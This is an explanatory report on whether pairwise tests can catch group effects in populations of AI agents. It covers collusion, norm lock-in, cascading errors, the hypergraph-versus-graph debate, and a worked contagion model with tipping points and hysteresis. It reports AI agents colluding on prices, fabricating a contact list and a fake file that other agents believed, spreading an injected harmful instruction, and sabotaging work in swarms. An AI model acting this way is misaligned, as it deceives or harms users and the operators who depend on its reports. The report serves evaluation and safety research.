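# Group interactions beyond pairs in populations of AI agents

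## Group interactions and the risks they might change

A group interaction, in a population of AI agents, is one in which an agent responds to several others jointly rather than to each separately. For example, three agents might review a fourth agent's code. Under an additive rule, each objection adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the fourth agent withdraws the code, so two objections give 40% and three give 60%. Under a joint rule, the fourth agent ignores a lone objection and withdraws the code only if at least two reviewers object together. An engineer who tested the reviewers one at a time could work out the additive rule, because each reviewer's 20-point effect appears even when it objects alone. Under the joint rule, the same engineer would see no withdrawals and wrongly conclude that the agent never heeds review.

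Several harms that worry AI safety researchers arise only when agents interact. Pricing agents may together keep prices high, a population may settle into a habit that nobody can change, or an error may spread from agent to agent. Careful tests on pairs may be enough to study these cases unless agents respond to combinations of other agents, in which case testing one or two at a time will miss part of what happens.

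### The basic terms

An *agent* here is an AI system, usually a language model with instructions and memory, that acts and responds to others, like the code reviewers above. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, adds that an agent must work in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. An agent's *update rule* gives its next state from its own state and the states of the agents it sees, for example "Withdraw the code if two reviewers object". Nobody writes such a rule down for a language model, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

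In a *pairwise model*, each other agent has a separate influence, and these influences combine by a stated rule such as a sum, as with the 20 points per objection. A *group effect* is a joint influence of several agents that differs from the sum of their separate influences on a stated scale. For example, two objections may succeed together when each alone does nothing. Whether a group effect appears can depend on the scale. Suppose each objection has an independent 20% chance of persuading the author. Two objections then succeed with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, which is less than 40% even though the reviewers have no joint influence. If we instead measure the logarithm of the probability that the author is not persuaded, the two contributions add exactly.

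A *graph* records who meets whom as links that each join two agents, such as three links from the author to its three reviewers. A *hypergraph* records groups of any size, called hyperedges, so a single hyperedge can represent a review meeting of all four. The *projection* of a hypergraph is the graph made by linking every two agents that share a group. The four-agent meeting projects to six links, the same six that separate one-to-one conversations between every two of the agents would give. The projection therefore doesn't show whether the four met together, though researchers disagreed in 2026 about when a model on a hypergraph reduces to one on a graph.

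The corresponding distinction for the spread of behaviour is between simple and complex contagion. In *simple contagion*, each exposure acts independently and one can be enough, as when an agent obeys a malicious instruction in any message it reads. *Complex contagion* needs reinforcement from several sources, as when an agent changes its answer only after two different peers have given the new one, and not after one peer repeats it.

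### Population size, group size and interaction order

The word "group" can lead readers to confuse three numbers. Population size is the number of agents in the system. Group size is the number that meet at once. *Interaction order* is the number of agents whose states must appear together in at least one term of the update rule, however one writes the rule.

If 1,000 agents meet only in pairs, there are 499,500 possible meetings. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger case, a simulation by Gu and colleagues with up to a million agents. One doctored image spread a harmful instruction through the whole population, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the population's size. Because the agents chatted in pairs and a single exposure could infect an agent, the speed came from the number of agents rather than from any joint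 influence.

Let *a* and *b* each equal 1 if the corresponding reviewer objects and 0 if it does not, and suppose the author responds only while its code still stands. Under the additive rule, each term combines the author's state with one reviewer's, so the interaction has order two. The joint rule needs the product *ab*, which equals 1 only if both reviewers object, so its order is three. A sum of separate contributions from *a* and *b* cannot replace this product, because each contribution would have to be zero when only that reviewer objects, and the sum would then be zero when both object. With a third reviewer *c*, the rule "at least two object" becomes *ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*. The last term keeps the total at 1 when all three object, and it raises the order to four. Writing the rule as a threshold on the number of objections shortens the formula but does not change the order.

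The size of a meeting does not determine the interaction order. Four agents can share a chat channel while each weighs the others' messages one by one, which keeps the order low. A higher order can also arise from conversations between pairs. For example, an agent with memory may talk to two reviewers separately and change its code only after the second objection. If the agent's memory counts as part of its state, each update involves only two agents, but over both conversations the agent's response depends on the two reviewers jointly. Anyone who reports an interaction order therefore has to say what period one update covers.

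Readers can easily mistake findings about group size for findings about joint influence. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews evidence that adding members helps a team up to a point, after which coordination overhead and weaker individual accountability reduce the gain. That could happen whether members influence each other individually or jointly.

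How often deployed agents meet in larger groups is uncertain. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of firms in mid-2026 and report that deliberately connected agents are still rare outside coding. When several agents work in sequence, one usually hands the task to the next and only one is active at a time. Many agents are more likely to meet in shared documents, calendars and codebases, without anyone having planned it.

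### Three risks

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, typically in a market where the public benefits from competition. Sellers' agents can collude without communicating. Each may learn from past prices that rivals match every cut and follow every rise, and prices then settle above the competitive level. The best-known field evidence, which predates language-model agents, comes from German petrol markets with two stations, where margins rose by 28% after the stations adopted adaptive pricing software. These markets had no third seller whose presence could alter how the two responded to each other, so at least some collusion seems to need no group effect.

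Lock-in is the persistence of a shared norm or belief that has become hard to reverse. Risk reports cover it less, partly because norms are also useful. Hammond and colleagues recommend norms as a remedy for miscoordination, but they also ran an experiment in which conflicting norms caused it. They trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull to the left). Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A convention that works in one place can be hazardous in another, so it matters how easily a population can change it.

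A case in Reid and colleagues comes closer to lock-in. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days looking for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The file reached every agent, so each could have been fooled by it independently, or the agents may have reinforced one another's belief once they all held it. The episode does not separate these explanations. Standard conformity benchmarks would not have helped, because they measure how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer but not whether it can later be talked out of it.

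Cascading errors begin when one agent makes a mistake and the next accepts it as valid input. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered factual questions about the original using the new text, and its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version. Each rewrite drew only on the one before it, so the cascade was pairwise by design. Joint influence is more plausible where agents deliberate or vote. An earlier Gradient Institute study, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), lists this risk separately as conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.

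Agents can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. The Gradient Institute's 2026 report cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. So three reviewers with similar training may all object because they share a blind spot, and this could look just like a group effect in a log of their behaviour.

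### What follows for evaluation

Sources broadly agree that testing single agents is not enough. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that a collection of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, writes that examining individual agents cannot identify multi-agent failures. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about collusion and cascading failures, and *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes collusion and conformity to collective dynamics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes in its definition of multi-agent risk both collusion, which it attributes to incentives, and cascading failures, which it attributes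 to the structure of the system.

All these statements contrast one agent with a system, and two agents already make a system. The statements could therefore all be true even if tests on pairs caught every problem. Whether pair tests are enough is a separate question for each risk, and the answer changes what a tester has to do.

| Risk | If influence is pairwise | If there is a group effect |
|---|---|---|
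| Collusion | Trials with two pricing agents, repeated for each pairing, predict prices in a larger market | Two agents may compete in trials and still hold prices up once a third seller follows, so trials need a realistic number of sellers |
| Lock-in of norms | The rates at which an agent copies one partner, and later switches back, predict how long a norm lasts | An agent may resist each dissenter alone and yield to several at once, so trials must vary how many dissent together |
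| Cascading errors | The error rate at each handoff predicts how far a mistake travels | A checker may reject one mistaken colleague and accept two that agree, so trials must confront it with several |

Evaluation would take far fewer tests if agents influenced each other only in pairs. Ten models form 55 pairs and 220 groups of three, counting groups that include copies of the same model. A population of 1,000 distinct agents has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes even the number of pairs as an obstacle, since model calls can grow with the square of the number of agents. A tester who expects group effects has to choose which groups to test.

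Pairwise risks and group effects also call for different records and remedies. For a pairwise risk, a log of who messaged whom may suffice, and an operator can reduce the danger by cutting or slowing contacts. For a group effect, the log must also show who was present together, and an operator might help by splitting a large meeting into smaller ones without changing how often each pair talks. Reid and colleagues suggest several controls against false consensus, two of which, blind voting and a planted dissenter, change what an agent sees at one time. These two could work by breaking up a joint influence or just by removing some of the separate influences.

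Their advice to begin testing in a sandbox with few agents and add complexity slowly is sensible, but if agents follow something like the joint rule, the two-agent stage will reveal no problem however dangerous the full system is. Tests on pairs could also overstate the risk, because an agent that believes one surprising report might grow suspicious of five identical ones. Pairwise interactions can still cause serious harm, as the million infected agents show.

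### Where the ideas come from

Research on joint influence began with people. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first person riots. In 2007 Damon Centola and Michael Macy used the term complex contagion for the spread of behaviour that needs reinforcement, and showed that long-distance ties, which speed up the spread of news or disease, can slow it. From about 2019 physicists, among them Iacopo Iacopini and colleagues, modelled contagion on hypergraphs and related structures, where exposure to a whole group can have its own effect and produce tipping points. Experiments with language-model agents came last, including one by Shiiku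 and colleagues (2025), described by Sucholutsky and colleagues, that placed 625 humans or AI agents in a network to choose and rewrite their neighbours' stories. By August 2026 Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had reported coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in swarms of Claude agents, and warned that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted results for the whole swarm.

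To find out whether one of the three risks depends on group effects, researchers first need to specify which agents meet, what update rule they follow, and on what scale their separate influences should add up. They can then use the rule to derive predictions for the population. The useful predictions are those on which a pairwise model and a group model disagree. The next step is to measure how real agents respond to one, two or many others. Researchers can then test the predictions, both in experiments that regroup agents while each pair meets as often as before and in the records of live platforms. Collusion, lock-in and cascading errors are worth judging only after these results are available, and each needs a separate judgment because group effects may drive one of them and not the others.

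## Stating the claim: who meets, and how each agent responds

A researcher who reports that a population of agents "needs more than pairs" may be making a claim about the record of who met, the update rule, what the data can distinguish, or the mechanism behind the behaviour. In *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026) separate these four questions and argue that participants in the 2026 dispute over groups and pairs often conflate them.

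The code author and its three reviewers illustrate each claim. The record must include more than pairs if a list of who met whom omits something relevant, such as the fact that all four agents attended one meeting. The update rule must include more than pairs if the author's response cannot be written as a sum of contributions from individual reviewers. Data show a need for more than pairs only if they are evidence against the pairwise alternatives, and a log in which no two reviewers ever objected together cannot provide that evidence. The mechanism involves more than pairs if the group acts as a unit, for example if the reviewers vote and send the author one verdict instead of three messages.

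A system may need groups to describe who meets but not how each agent responds, or the reverse. When agents share a channel but weigh each message separately, only the record of who meets needs to include groups. When the author remembers one private objection until it hears a second, only the update rule needs to include them.

### One group of four or four groups of three

Rommens and colleagues use four agents, each either active or inactive, to show the gap between a record of who meets and the rule for how each agent responds. In one version, all four belong to a single group. In the other, they form every possible group of three: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Every pair of agents shares a group in both versions, so both have the same projection, a graph with all six links. The rule is also worded the same way in both versions. An agent is active at the next step if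 all the other members of at least one of its groups are active now.

| How many of agents 2, 3 and 4 are active | Agent 1 in one group of four | Agent 1 in the groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Inactive | Inactive |
| Two | Inactive | Active |
| Three | Active | Active |

Suppose agents 2 and 3 are active and agent 4 is not. If all four agents meet as one group, agent 1 stays inactive because agent 4 is inactive. If they meet in groups of three, agent 1 becomes active because the other two members of {1, 2, 3} are active. The projection and the rule stated in words are therefore not enough to predict whether agent 1 becomes active.

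A log of the agents' behaviour may not distinguish the two versions either. Four agents have 16 possible joint states. In six of them (no agent active, exactly one active, or all four active), both versions lead to the same next state, which is also one of the six. A log that starts in one of these six states therefore can't distinguish the versions, however long it runs. From any of the other ten states, the versions differ at the first update.

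If agent 1 acts when two others are active, the tester can rule out the single group of four, but this does not show that groups of three exist. Both rules depend only on how many other agents are active, so an ordinary graph with the instruction "act if at least two neighbours are active" gives the same behaviour as the groups of three. To detect the grouping, a tester has to keep the number of active neighbours fixed and vary how they are spread across groups. For example, if agent 1 belongs to {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} under the same rule, it acts when 2 and 3 are active but not when 2 and 4 are. Rommens and colleagues point out that such a difference proves sensitivity to groups, but finding no difference in one such trial does not prove that only the total matters.

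### What a graph can reproduce

For years, many network scientists assumed that graphs could describe only pairwise interactions. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (Battiston and colleagues, 2020), an influential review, presents hyperedges as the most general way to represent interactions among larger groups. *Graphs are maximally expressive for higher-order interactions* (Peixoto, Peel and colleagues, February 2026) argues against this view.

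In a graph, a link between two agents means that one agent's state can affect the other's, but it does not specify how. The general rule for agent *i* is a function *f*(*x*ᵢ, states of *i*'s neighbours), and *f* can combine the neighbours' states in any way. Such models date back to at least 1969, when Stuart Kauffman proposed gene networks in which each gene follows an arbitrary table that lists a response for every combination of its inputs.

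In any hypergraph model, an agent's next state depends on its own state and the states of the agents that share a group with it. Those agents are exactly its neighbours in the projection, so the modeller can discard the groups, keep the projection, and give each agent the same function as before. In the four-agent example, agent 1's function is either "act if all three neighbours are active" or "act if at least two are", and the graph model behaves exactly like the hypergraph model it replaces.

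Peixoto and colleagues call hypergraph models a special case of graph models. In the hypergraph models they consider, each group contributes one shared function to the rules of all its members. Graph models don't require this, so agent 5 can respond jointly to agents 1, 3 and 6 while agent 1 responds to agents 4 and 5, a pattern that no set of shared groups can produce. They add that abrupt transitions, which many researchers had attributed to hypergraphs, also occur on graphs with no closed groups if agents respond jointly to their neighbors.

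They accept that a projection loses information. The groups {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and {4, 5, 6} also produce links among agents 2, 4 and 5, who never met as a group. To fix this, they colour each link by the group it came from, so that the original groups can be recovered. An operator of AI agents can do the same by adding a meeting identifier to each entry in a log of pairwise contacts.

The result should reassure testers less than the paper's title might suggest. Peixoto and colleagues reserve the word "pairwise" for rules of the form *g*(*x*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), which add an agent's own term to a separate term for each neighbour, and they consider such rules the exception. A graph can represent a joint rule, but tests with one reviewer at a time will still miss it. Both sides agree that joint influence is common, so their dispute is mostly about how to write it down. In *Higher orders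 need higher standards*, a blog post about the paper, Peixoto (2026) also accepts that where hypergraphs describe or predict a system better, researchers should prefer them.

### Where the grouping goes

Rommens and colleagues accept the proof but reject the conclusion that graphs contain hypergraphs. To reproduce the four-agent example on a graph, the modeller must know whether to give agent 1 the "all three" function or the "at least two" function. That choice depends on the groups that the projection discarded, so the information about groups is now in the rule instead of the structure. They also object that the ranking compares graphs with unrestricted rules to hypergraphs with restricted rules. It therefore orders those two classes of model, but shows little about graphs and hypergraphs in general.

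*Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics* (Moutuou, 2026) similarly distinguishes reproducing the dynamics from representing the structure. In this account, the graph and its functions together reproduce a hypergraph model, because the graph alone does not determine the functions. Moutuou's example has three agents who each move towards the average of all three. If their estimates are 30, 60 and 90, the average is 60, so the agent at 30 is pulled up by 30. Separate pairwise pulls of 10 from the agent at 60 and 20 from the agent at 90 have the same combined effect.

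The two descriptions predict the same movement unless someone intervenes. Cancelling a single joint meeting removes the whole pull of 30. If the agents instead hold three separate conversations, an operator can cancel the one between the agents at 30 and 90 and leave a pull of 10. So whether agents meet jointly or in pairs can matter in practice even when the update rule is pairwise.

### Interaction order

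Rommens and colleagues also prove that rewriting a rule cannot change its interaction order. The proof uses a calculation based on an agent's responses. Agent 1's response is 1 if it acts and 0 if it does not. The joint influence of agents 2, 3 and 4 on agent 1 is its response when all three are active, minus the sum of its three responses when exactly two are active, plus the sum of its three responses when exactly one is active, minus its response when none are active. Any contribution that depends on only one or two of the three agents cancels out.

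In the single group of four, the result is 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1. In the groups of three, it is 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. Neither is zero, so both rules need a term in which all three agents appear together, and both have order three. The calculation uses only the responses, so it gives the same answer whether a modeller writes the rule on a graph, a hypergraph or anything else. The order can also exceed the number of partners an agent has in any one group. In the groups of three, agent 1 has only two partners per group, but its rule links three other agents because the condition "at least one of my groups" depends on all of its groups.

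Researchers count the order in different ways, so two teams can report different orders for the same behaviour. Agent 1's rule doesn't depend on its own state, so the order here is three. In the code-review example, "at least two of three reviewers object" had order four because the rule also depended on the author's own state. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, always counts the affected agent and would give both four-agent rules order four.

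The order of an interaction depends on which variables the model includes. Lacasa (2026), in *On the equivalence between nonlinear graph-based dynamics and linear dynamics on higher-order networks*, shows how adding variables can remove a joint term. For example, if agent 4's state changes at a rate of *x*₄ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, giving the group {1, 2, 3} its own state, equal to *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, turns agent 4's rule into a sum of two separate terms. For most rules with interesting behaviour, an exact rewriting needs infinitely many such group states. Lacasa sees no obvious way to decide in advance whether the joint rule or the version with group states is closer to reality.

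For AI agents, the extra variable may be a real object. Suppose three reviewers each add a mark to a shared document, and the author withdraws the code when it sees two marks. If the tester counts the document as part of the system, each reviewer affects only the document, and the document affects the author. If the tester leaves it out, the reviewers appear to influence the author jointly. Pérez-Reche warns that leaving out a shared intermediary, or recording at too coarse a time resolution, can make pairwise influences look like a group effect. Both descriptions are accurate, but a tester has to say whether the reported order is for the system with the document or without it.

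### Comparing descriptions by length

If a graph with unrestricted rules can reproduce everything, then a good fit is no evidence in its favour. Rommens and colleagues propose to compare models by the total length of the message needed to convey the data:

length = bits for the structure + bits for the rule, given the structure + bits for what the model fails to predict

The last part is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to the data. An event with a probability of one half under the model adds one bit, and an event with a probability of one eighth adds three. The model with the shortest total ranks first, so a simple model with small errors can rank above a perfect but complicated one.

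The rule can be very long. A table that lists an agent's response to every combination of its own state and those of *n* neighbours takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ bits if all states are yes or no. That is 16 bits for three neighbours, 2,048 for ten and about two million for twenty. A hypergraph with the short instruction "act if everyone else in one of your groups is active" avoids the table but must include a list of groups.

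Listing groups as pairs can also take more bits than listing their members. In a population of 1,000 agents, naming one agent takes about 10 bits. A separate group of four takes about 40 bits as a list of members, and about 120 as six links with two names each. Rommens and colleagues prove that for separate groups of size *k* in a large population, the list of links is longer by a factor that approaches *k* − 1. Listing members saves nothing if the rule never uses the groups, because the graph model then doesn't need to record them. When many groups overlap and agents only average, a graph with nearly uniform weights may be much shorter than the list of groups.

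A short rule can still have a high order. "Act if an odd number of the others are active" fits on one line whether there are three agents or 300, but it needs a term that contains all of them. Tests on pairs may therefore not be enough, even when the rule is short.

The verdict depends on how the researcher encodes structures and rules. Rommens and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the length of the structure, the length of the rule, the prediction error on new data, and whether the preferred order stays the same under other reasonable encodings. Their examples are all constructed or theoretical, so it is not yet known how stable such verdicts are for real populations. Peixoto and colleagues also want researchers to choose between graphs and hypergraphs using evidence about parsimony and prediction, so the two sides nearly agree on this point.

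### When a group reduces to weighted pairs

Averaging is the simplest group influence that reduces to influence between pairs. In 2020 Neuhäuser, Mellor and Lambiotte studied agents whose states vary continuously, such as estimates. According to Llabrés, Toral and colleagues (2026), in *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions*, the key result of that line of work is that linear influence within groups is always equivalent to influence between pairs with suitable weights. When the agents in a meeting of any size all move to the common average, each agent's movement is a sum of pairwise influences. With 1,000 agents, it is the sum of 999 influences, each one thousandth of the difference between another agent's estimate and its own.

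Llabrés and colleagues extend the question to agents that hold one of two opinions. At each step, one agent picks one of its groups at random, looks at the fraction φ of the other members who disagree with it, and switches opinion with probability *f*(φ). They replace this with a pairwise process in which the agent picks one other agent, with probability equal to that other agent's weight, and copies its opinion.

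They calculate the weights group by group. The weights within a group must add up to the chance of picking that group, and the weights of the members who disagree must add up to that chance multiplied by *f*(φ). Within a group, members who hold the same opinion get equal weights. An agent that belongs to several groups receives a weight from each. The resulting process gives every agent exactly the same chance of switching as the original, for any hypergraph.

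In their illustration, agent A belongs to three groups: {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, C, D}. Suppose first that *f*(φ) = φ, so the chance of switching is proportional to disagreement. A picks each group with probability 1/3 and then in effect copies one of its other members at random. This gives each of the other agents a fixed weight that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. B's weight is 1/3, D's is 1/6, and C's is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, because C appears both alone with A and in the group with D.

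Now let *f*(φ) = φ², so that a divided group has little influence on an agent. If only one of C and D disagrees with A, the group {A, C, D} persuades A with probability 1/4 rather than 1/2. The table shows the total chance that A switches when B agrees with A.

| Who disagrees with A | Chance of switching if *f*(φ) = φ | Chance of switching if *f*(φ) = φ² |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| D only | 1/6 | 1/12 |
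| C and D | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect under the proportional rule, but fall short of it by 1/6 under the squared rule, which is a group effect on the probability scale. The pairwise process still reproduces this effect, but only because the weights change. C's weight is 5/12 when C alone disagrees and 1/2 when D disagrees too, so A would have to know D's opinion to set its probability of copying C. Llabrés and colleagues call this process pairwise because A copies one agent at a time, but it is not pairwise in the sense used here because C's influence is not separate from D's.

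The mapping requires that an agent never switches when everyone agrees with it, that it always switches when the whole group disagrees, and that agents update one at a time. A language-model agent may break the first two conditions by changing its answer when no one disagrees or by holding out against a unanimous group. If all members of a group update at once, no exact pairwise version of this kind exists.

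Cozzo (2026), in *Neither graphs nor hypergraphs*, relaxes the condition on unanimous groups and asks how much a researcher has to know about the meetings. For a linear response, even one with a constant chance of switching unprompted, the researcher only needs to know how often each pair of agents shares a group, with less weight for larger groups. For a squared response, the researcher also needs to know how often each pair of other agents appears together in the agent's groups. In general, a polynomial response of degree *q* involves at most *q* other agents at a time, even in meetings of thousands. A threshold response has no such limit and can require the full record of who met with whom at each group size. An operator who does not yet know how the agents respond would therefore benefit from logging complete meetings.

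### What a tester must declare in advance

For Pérez-Reche, whether a model with groups reduces to a simpler one depends on which simpler models are allowed, what they must reproduce, and how much error is acceptable. Anyone testing AI agents also has to state the scale on which influences add, because any of these four choices can reverse the conclusion.

A tester should define the class of pairwise models by stating whether weights may change with the agents' states, whether agents have memory, and whether shared objects count as variables. The squared rule counts as pairwise only if weights may change. If the class includes every possible rule on a graph, some rule will always fit, so the test can't rule out a pairwise explanation.

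The scale needs the same care. Suppose an agent acts when exactly one of two others is active. Give one of them a score of 1 and the other a score of 2, and the agent acts when the active agents' scores total 1 or 2. The scores simply add, even though each agent cancels the other's effect. Rommens and colleagues use this case to show that recoding can hide a joint influence without removing it, so a tester who picks the scale after seeing the data could explain away any group effect. Whether simple contagion counts as pairwise also depends on the scale. Peixoto and colleagues call it not fully pairwise, because a healthy agent stays healthy only if none of its neighbours infects it, but it counts as pairwise on the logarithmic scale from the example of two independent objections.

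The choice of outcome can matter as much as the rule in deciding whether a model can ignore groups. Llabrés and colleagues simulated the squared rule alongside a simpler model that ignores groups and squares the fraction of all an agent's neighbours who disagree with it. In well-connected populations, the simpler model predicted the lasting level of disagreement between neighbours well but got the time to consensus wrong. With very many connections, agents that meet in threes take about twice as long to reach consensus as agents in very large groups, whereas the simpler model gives the same time for every group size. So a tester could ignore groups when measuring how much agents disagree, but not when measuring how quickly a norm takes hold. Pérez-Reche adds that a qualitative outcome, such as whether a sudden jump occurs, is the easiest for a simpler model to match and therefore the least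 informative.

The tolerated error should depend on how much harm a wrong prediction would do. For the code reviewers, a tester might declare that each reviewer has a fixed weight, that authors remember nothing from earlier rounds, and that the weights add on the log-odds of withdrawal (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of withdrawing the code and the chance of keeping it). The tester could then predict the share of faulty code that authors withdraw within five rounds, with a tolerance of three percentage points. If the best such model missed by ten points on new data, and sampling error was too small to explain the gap, the tester could reject that class of models. A group effect would be one explanation, but a pairwise model in which authors remember earlier objections might still predict the share within the tolerance.

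## Working out what group influence predicts: tipping points and lasting consensus

Researchers can use an update rule to calculate how a behaviour would spread through a population with and without joint influence. *Simplicial models of social contagion* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It models people, but the mathematics applies to any agents that copy each other. In the model, joint influence can create a tipping point and a consensus that outlasts the conditions that produced it.

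### A model with pairs and triads

Suppose some agents in a large population have picked up a bad habit, such as marking code as tested without running the tests. At each step, an adopter drops the habit with probability μ, and a non-adopter picks it up from each adopting contact with probability β. Agents also meet in groups of three, called triads. If two members of a triad have adopted the habit, the third has a probability β₃ of adopting it from the group, in addition to the two pairwise chances.

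For example, let μ be 5%, β 0.2% and β₃ 2.1%. Two adopters who talk to an agent separately give it about a 0.4% chance of adopting at each step. If the three are in a triad, the group effect β₃ raises that chance to about 2.5%.

To move from single agents to the population, Iacopini and colleagues assume that everyone mixes evenly and that one agent's state says nothing about another's. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation. Let *r* be the share of agents that have adopted, *k* the average number of contacts per agent and *k*₃ the average number of triads. The share then changes at the rate

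d*r*/d*t* = −μ*r* + β*k* *r*(1 − *r*) + β₃*k*₃ *r*²(1 − *r*)

The first term is the loss of adopters who drop the habit. The second is spread through pairs. Non-adopters are a fraction 1 − *r* of the population, and each has *kr* adopting contacts on average. The third is spread through triads. It contains *r*² because both other members must have adopted, which happens with probability *r* × *r* under even mixing.

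Dividing by μ leaves only two parameters:

d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + (1 − *r*)(*ar* + *br*²), with *a* = β*k*/μ and *b* = β₃*k*₃/μ

One unit of time is now the average time an adopter keeps the habit. The parameter *a* is the number of agents that a lone adopter would convert through pairs before dropping the habit, and *b* is the strength of the triads. With 20 contacts and six triads per agent, the percentages above give *a* = 0.8 and *b* ≈ 2.5.

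### When two outcomes are stable

The share stops changing when d*r*/d*t* = 0. This always holds at *r* = 0, because the model has no way for the habit to start by itself. Any other steady state must satisfy

(1 − *r*)(*a* + *br*) = 1

The left side is the number of new adopters that each current adopter produces before dropping the habit. The share grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

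Without triads, *b* = 0 and the number is *a*(1 − *r*), which always falls as the habit spreads. Whatever share of agents starts with the habit, it dies out if *a* is below 1 and settles at a share of 1 − 1/*a* if *a* is above 1.

With triads, the number can rise before it falls, because a more common habit fills more triads with two adopters. It starts at *a* when the habit is rare and peaks at (*a* + *b*)²/4*b*, when the share is (*b* − *a*)/2*b*. Suppose *a* is below 1 but the peak is above 1. A rare habit then dies out while a more common one grows. The peak is above 1 when *a* is greater than 2√*b* − *b*. If *b* were 1 or less, no value of *a* between that limit and 1 would put the peak at a positive share. Two stable outcomes therefore exist when

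*b* > 1 and 2√*b* − *b* < *a* < 1

Under the same conditions, the habit either disappears or persists depending on how common it was at the start, which is called bistability. If *b* is above 4, the lower limit is negative, so triads can sustain the habit without any pairwise influence.

Solving the steady-state condition gives the two shares:

*r* = [(*b* − *a*) ± √((*a* + *b*)² − 4*b*)] / 2*b*

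The larger is stable. The smaller is the critical mass, the share of initial adopters that the habit needs to take over.

### A worked case

For *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2.5, the square root is √(3.3² − 10) = √0.89, or about 0.943. The two shares are (1.7 − 0.943)/5 ≈ 15% and (1.7 + 0.943)/5 ≈ 53%.

We can check this by comparing losses with gains. At a share of 10%, adopters drop the habit at a rate of 0.100 and new ones appear at 0.9 × (0.08 + 0.025) = 0.0945, so the habit shrinks. At 20%, the losses are 0.200 and the gains are 0.8 × (0.16 + 0.10) = 0.208, so the habit grows. In a population of 1,000 agents, a habit that begins with 100 adopters should fade, and one that begins with 200 should grow to about 530.

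If we remove the triads and keep *a* at 0.8, every starting share falls to zero. But this also removes most of the influence in the system. A fairer comparison makes up for the loss by raising *a* to 2.12, which gives the same final share as before, 53%. Every starting share then leads to that level, however small it is, so stronger pairwise influence can reproduce the final share but not the critical mass.

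Iacopini and colleagues tested the approximation by simulating 2,000 agents, each with about 20 contacts and six triads. At *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 2.5, the formula gives a critical mass of 20% and a final share of 50%. In the simulations, the habit died out when it started below the calculated critical mass and lasted when it started above it. They also ran the model on enlarged versions of contact networks recorded in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. In all four, as *a* rose, the habit appeared gradually when *b* was 0.8 and suddenly when *b* was 2. Although the contacts came from real people, the researchers assumed the triad rule, so these runs are not evidence that people follow it.

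### Raising and lowering the influence

The table gives the critical mass and the lasting share for *b* = 2.5.

| Pairwise strength *a* | Critical mass | Lasting share above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None is large enough | 0% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 57% |
| 1.0 | Any start will do | 60% |
| 1.2 | Any start will do | 64% |

Suppose at least 1% of agents always have the habit by accident. An operator slowly increases how often agents talk in pairs, which raises *a*. When *a* is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, this 1% is below the critical mass and the habit stays rare. Just before *a* reaches 1, the critical mass falls to 1%, and the habit jumps to about 60% of the population.

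The operator now lowers *a* again. At 0.9, 57% of agents hold the habit, compared with 1% at the same value on the way up. The share falls to 53% at 0.8 and 46% at 0.7. It collapses only when *a* drops below about 0.66, at which point 37% of agents still hold the habit. This is hysteresis, in which an outcome persists after the pressure that produced it is removed. Experimenters can look for the same effect in language-model agents by raising and then lowering the peer pressure on them.

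Hysteresis would make a bad norm hard to undo. At *a* = 0.8, undoing the last increase in contact does not remove the norm. The operator can instead reset enough agents to bring the norm's share below 15%, which means about 380 of the 530 adopters in a population of 1,000, or weaken the triads. The consensus collapses if *b* falls from 2.5 to below about 2.09, a cut of one sixth, even if every pair talks as often as before.

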